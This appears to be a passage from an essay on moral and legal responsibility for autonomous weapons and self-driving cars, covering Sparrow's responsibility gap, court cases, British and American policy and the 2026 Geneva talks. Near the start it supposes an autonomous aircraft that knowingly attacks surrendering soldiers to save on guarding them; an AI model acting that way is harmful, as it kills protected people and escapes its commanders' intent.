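In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. Its software registers the surrender and attacks anyway, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would require too many troops.

A human pilot who did this would be a war criminal. Sparrow considered three candidates to take the blame instead and ruled each of them out:

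1. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people, in which case the army accepted the risk. If the weapon also learns from experience, they can't predict or control what it does later. Sparrow compared blaming them with blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
2. The commander who sent the weapon accepted some risk too, as commanders do when they order artillery fire. But a shell doesn't choose its target. The more a weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the officer who launched it.
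3. The machine can't take the blame unless people can punish it. Sparrow thought that punishment has to make the offender suffer, and it is hard to see how anyone could make a machine suffer.

He held that nobody may fight a war by means that leave no one responsible for the deaths, so he concluded that using such a weapon would be wrong.

The argument applies only to a machine independent enough to free people from blame but unable to bear the blame itself. Sparrow compared it to a child soldier, whom commanders can't fully control but who is too young to be fully responsible. Arkin's governor and MinAI are much simpler. If either attacked surrendering soldiers, investigators would look for a failed sensor, a badly written rule or a constraint that somebody had switched off. A weapon that learned its restraint in training would be closer to Sparrow's case, because there might be no faulty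 rule to trace back to the person who wrote it.

### Can people take the blame for what they couldn't predict?

Bellaby thinks there are always people to blame. He asks whether each person involved owed a duty of care to the people who might be hurt, whether they knew or should have known what might happen, and whether their decision helped to cause the harm. In his view, blaming a general doesn't reduce the blame on a minister, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount that people divide between them.

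On this view, a programmer who has worked carefully bears only a little responsibility, because other people make decisions between the programming and the killing. But Bellaby insists, against Sparrow, that the programmer's responsibility is never zero. Commanders and policymakers bear the most, since they decide whether to use the weapon, against whom and within what limits. He regards the soldier who presses the launch button as causally insignificant, because refusing would make no difference to what the weapon does. This last step is doubtful, because a member of a firing squad could say the same and most people would still hold him partly responsible.

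Bellaby's account closes the gap, but it would require punishing politicians and officers for unjustified deaths as if they had caused them directly, even though they had no control over the particular attack. This is roughly what Sparrow considered unfair. The two philosophers disagree about whether anyone is to blame, but both conclude that armies shouldn't use these weapons.

The unfairness may be smaller than it looks, because people can deserve blame for taking a risk without knowing how it will turn out. A man who fires a rifle into a wood for fun is to blame if he hits someone, even though he couldn't predict whom. A commander is reckless if she sends a weapon into a town knowing that it sometimes attacks people who surrender, and negligent if she never tried to find out. This leaves a gap in responsibility only when everybody took proper care and the weapon still killed someone it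 shouldn't have.

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed filling that remaining gap with a volunteer, a person of high rank who would agree beforehand to answer for whatever the weapon did. This would give the victims' families someone to pursue and give the volunteer a strong reason to test the weapon thoroughly. But agreeing to accept punishment doesn't make a person guilty, and some families might feel they had been given a scapegoat.

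If no person was at fault, it is unclear whether anyone wronged the victim. Lightning can kill a man without violating his rights, because it has no duty to spare him, and a machine that isn't a moral agent has no duties either. But a victim's family seems to have a stronger complaint if a weapon killed him than if lightning did, because people built the weapon, released it near him and expected to benefit from it. That is a good reason to compensate the family even if nobody was careless, since people can owe compensation without deserving punishment.

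### Fewer deaths or more justice?

A harder problem arises if machines kill fewer people by mistake than soldiers do. Suppose soldiers in some war would wrongly kill 20 civilians, and a court could trace each death to someone at fault. Machines in the same war would wrongly kill 5, and nobody would be at fault. Using soldiers would preserve accountability, but 15 more civilians would die.

That choice is hard to defend. Holding killers to account matters largely because people have a right not to be killed, so accepting more killings to have someone to punish gets the priorities backwards. But the families of the 5 would still lack the accountability that the families of the 20 would have had. If the machines killed 19 people instead of 5, that lack of accountability might well decide the matter.

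The 5 might also be different people from the 20. Self-driving cars may save thousands of people from drunk drivers, and then one of them may kill a cyclist, because of a software fault, whom any sober driver would have avoided. Her family can accept that the cars save lives overall and still want to know who is responsible for her death.

The example overstates how reliably humans are held accountable. After the Kunduz bombing, the US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. If soldiers rarely face trial for killing civilians by mistake, replacing them with machines loses less accountability than critics suggest.

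It also assumes that the number of deaths is fixed, but accountability affects that number. Companies and armies that have to answer for mistakes have more reason to find and correct them, so if nobody answers for the first 5 deaths, there may be more than 5 in the next war.

### How the law answers for cars

Rafaela Vasquez, the operator who had been watching her phone, was the only person convicted over the Tempe crash. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, but in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. In 2019 a prosecutor had decided there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had reached a private settlement with members of Elaine Herzberg's family.

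Vasquez was plainly at fault, but so were the people who designed a system that delayed braking and relied on one bored person to notice. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, the operator absorbs blame that might otherwise reach the company. The public may reinforce this. In experiments published in 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues described crashes in which a driver and an automated car sharing control had both made mistakes, and participants blamed the driver more than the car.

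In August 2025, a Miami jury divided the blame differently, finding a driver two-thirds responsible for a fatal crash and Tesla one-third. The driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and had bent down to find his phone when the car went through a junction and killed a young woman. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment. Tesla said it would appeal.

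A driverless taxi has no driver to share the blame. Cruise reportedly paid between $8 million and $12 million to the woman its car had dragged. In 2024 it also admitted filing a false report to influence the federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for the report rather than for the car's actions.

The United States still divides such cases among several bodies. NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls, states mostly decide who counts as the driver, and courts decide who pays. This can leave small gaps. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn, but could not write a ticket because the car had no driver. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send the company a violation notice instead.

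Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns the responsibilities more systematically:

| Who | What they answer for |
|---|---|
| The authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or developer | How the car drives itself |
| A licensed operator, if nobody in the car is in charge of it | Overseeing the journey and dealing with problems such as breakdowns |
| The user-in-charge, a person in the car who could drive it | Insurance, the car's condition, and driving after the car has asked them to take over |

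The user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. A company that gives regulators false or misleading safety information commits a crime, and the penalty is heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. An earlier law, from 2018, requires the insurer to pay injured people first, so they don't have to find the faulty code before they receive compensation. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

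The Act requires the government's safety principles to aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is a higher standard than the human average that Waymo uses in its crash statistics. A court or regulator applying the Act's standard to the Santa Monica crash would have to ask how fast a careful driver would have been going outside the school.

"Careful" here describes the standard of driving and doesn't imply that the car cares about anyone. Parliament assigned responsibility without deciding whether a car is a moral agent, and the scheme doesn't seem to depend on the answer. But ministers planned to bring the whole Act into force only in the second half of 2027, so its main rules are still largely untested.

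### American policy on autonomous weapons

For weapons, the rules are less settled and there is usually no insurer. The main American policy, the January 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so the appropriate level might sometimes be a single decision to activate the weapon.

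The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, says in a summary of its policy that people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. The policy doesn't settle who is at fault if they meet these duties and the weapon still kills the wrong person. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the policy an inadequate response to concerns about ethics and accountability. When it came out, an official told Breaking Defense that it did not prohibit any particular weapon.

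On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The update was supposed to ensure that the military adopts AI systems that respect the chain of command. The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the department has issued a new version.

In a letter to the defence secretary, the American senator Gallego (2026) worried that a rushed update could remove safeguards. He wrote that the 2023 version ensures that weapons work as intended, operate only within a set area, allow people to stop them and resist enemy manipulation. He also asked whether the group developing autonomous weapons had any staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm. Before the Minab school strike, the Pentagon had cut the teams that did this kind of work.

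According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The new doctrine says that the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide any. A Pentagon official responded that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a human is always involved in critical decisions. Both statements could be true, because the doctrine is about the future and the official was describing the present.

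The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that a Senate committee finished a draft defence bill in June 2026 that would require commanders and operators to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. The bill comes closer than the directive to specifying who answers for a death. But a person can be responsible on paper without enough information or time to decide well, as with the officers who had the final decision on targets in Gaza and spent 20 seconds on each.

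The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants to begin operating by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the command's approved mission, which is mostly about building cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers.

### Geneva, November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, so the dispute is about whether they also need rules of their own (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

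The treaty's members met for a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The conference decides by consensus, so any one of those three could have blocked the plan.

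Some delegations at the talks objected to the word "negotiate", so the countries compromised and agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, as the conference's president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A group of government experts now has two years to write it and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. A campaigner quoted in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* described it as "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Both descriptions seem fair. The experts have a clearer task than before, but the countries that refused to promise a treaty in November can refuse again in 2028.

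The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and restricts the rest. "It's not about banning all autonomous weapon systems," its official Cordula Droege said in The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*. Such a treaty could allow limited use of a system that shoots down incoming missiles, but it would ban a drone that targets enemy soldiers by itself, however accurate it was.

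### Would a weapon that reliably spared civilians satisfy its critics?

The Red Cross's second ban shows that reliability is only part of the dispute. Suppose engineers built an autonomous weapon that never attacked a civilian, a wounded soldier or anyone trying to surrender. It would answer some of the common objections completely and barely touch others:

| Objection | Does perfect restraint answer it? |
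|---|---|
| It will kill civilians by mistake | Yes |
| Nobody can predict whom it will attack | Partly, since it might attack any lawful target |
| Nobody will answer for its mistakes | Mostly, because there would be few mistakes to answer for |
| It kills without the right reasons | No |
| Letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity | No |
| It makes wars easier to start | No |
| Criminals and armed groups will copy it | No, since they could remove the restraint |

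Accountability is more complicated than the table suggests. A weapon with perfect restraint would leave Sparrow's surrendering soldiers alive, so there would be no deaths to blame anyone for. But governments can use such a weapon in a war they have no right to fight. Somebody must answer for that decision, and there is no responsibility gap because people made it.

The argument from dignity is that nobody should die because a machine sorted him into a category. It covers soldiers too, so sparing civilians doesn't answer it. One reply is that war is already undignified. An artillery crew may kill men they never see, and it isn't obvious that those men died with more dignity than if a drone had identified them. Defenders of the argument can answer that somebody at least decided to fire at them, and could have decided otherwise out of pity. The chance of pity matters most when a soldier is close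 enough to see his enemy, and much less when a missile is launched from 500 miles away.

Peter Asaro, whose criticism Bellaby cites, argued that autonomous weapons lower the threshold for going to war. Making the weapons better at sparing civilians could make this problem worse. If a weapon halved the civilian deaths in each war but governments fought three times as many wars because the weapon seemed humane, total civilian deaths would rise by half. Nobody knows whether governments would react this way, but the effect would not appear in any test of the weapon itself.

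Some critics will therefore change their minds if the engineering improves, but others have no reason to. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots before the Geneva conference, raised concerns about unlawful killings, algorithmic bias, human dignity and the erosion of accountability. An army that published excellent test results would still not have answered the concerns about dignity and accountability.

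### What the word "ethical" does

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins think describing a machine as ethical can be harmful, even if people bear all the responsibility. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), they examined the usual arguments for giving machines moral reasoning: that it would prevent harm, earn public trust, stop people misusing the machines, improve on human judgement and teach us about morality. They found none of these good enough, and argued that companies shouldn't develop such machines commercially until someone offers better ones.

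The first reason is the most important for cars and weapons. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that a machine built to avoid harming people is a safe machine, and engineers have long made machines safer without calling them moral. A car that brakes for children is no worse if we call it safe instead of moral. Calling it moral suggests that it can also recognise new kinds of wrong, and its makers may not have shown that it can.

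Bellaby thinks that complicated machine learning makes a weapon appear to make its own decisions, which creates the illusion that the people behind it are not responsible for the harm. He doesn't base this on the word "ethical", but the word could strengthen the illusion. After a drone strike on a wedding, a general could deflect blame by saying that the drone's ethical software had approved the target. If he had to say instead that his staff had set the certainty threshold at 0.8, people would ask who had chosen that number.

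The word "ethical" may also help to sell weapons. A parliament that would hesitate to buy a "killer robot" might approve an "ethical autonomous system" with the same sensors and error rate. Arkin named his component an "ethical governor" for what he hoped it would do, but a buyer could easily assume the name described what it had been shown to do.

Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan replied to van Wynsberghe and Robbins in *Making Moral Machines* (2021). They argued that machines will need moral skills as they take on more social roles, and that there are strong reasons to keep developing these skills responsibly. They also thought it more helpful to ask which kind of machine suits which purpose than to argue for or against moral machines in general. This seems right. A planner that divides risk between a cyclist and a passenger makes a trade-off with moral consequences, and calling the planner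 merely "safe" could hide that somebody chose how much weight to give each person's risk.

Arkin's defence is more urgent. He thinks there might be a moral duty to use autonomous weapons if they could kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, so refusing even to try would lead to innocent deaths. His argument supports the goal of protecting civilians, but it doesn't justify calling the governor ethical. An army could call it a "target filter" and it would protect civilians just as well. Arkin could reply that names influence what engineers aim for. A team told to build an ethical weapon may keep asking whose lives it still puts at risk after the lawyers are satisfied, when a team told to build a lawful one may stop.

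Experiments show that names and descriptions can change what people expect of a machine. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, told about 2,000 drivers only the names of five driver-assistance systems, all of which required the driver's attention. Forty-eight per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names.

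Adam Waytz and colleagues (2014) put people in a driving simulator. Some used an automated car named Iris that had a human voice, while others used one that drove identically but had no name or voice. The people who used Iris trusted their car more, and they blamed it less when another driver caused a crash that it could not avoid.

Other studies suggest that machines can change how people judge the humans involved. Tripat Gill (2020) found that people considered harm to a pedestrian more acceptable when a self-driving car caused it to protect its passenger than when they imagined doing the same to protect themselves at the wheel. They held the car responsible, which seemed to relieve them. The effect was weaker when the pedestrian was a child.

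Bertram Malle and colleagues (2019) described a human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone deciding whether to launch a missile strike on a terrorist compound, which would put a child's life at risk. Seventy-two per cent of participants were willing to judge the AI morally, and 51% were willing to judge the drone. Those who did so mostly held machines and people to the same standard, but they assigned blame differently, apparently because they saw the pilot as more a part of a chain of command than the machines. This would be worrying outside the laboratory, because autonomous weapons have commanders too.

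These experiments tested brand names, voices and imagined decisions, not the label "ethical". They make it plausible that the label would increase trust and move some blame from people to the machine, but they don't show how much. Researchers could find out fairly easily by describing the same mistaken drone strike to two groups, calling the drone's software an "ethical governor" for one and a "target filter" for the other, and asking both whom they blame.
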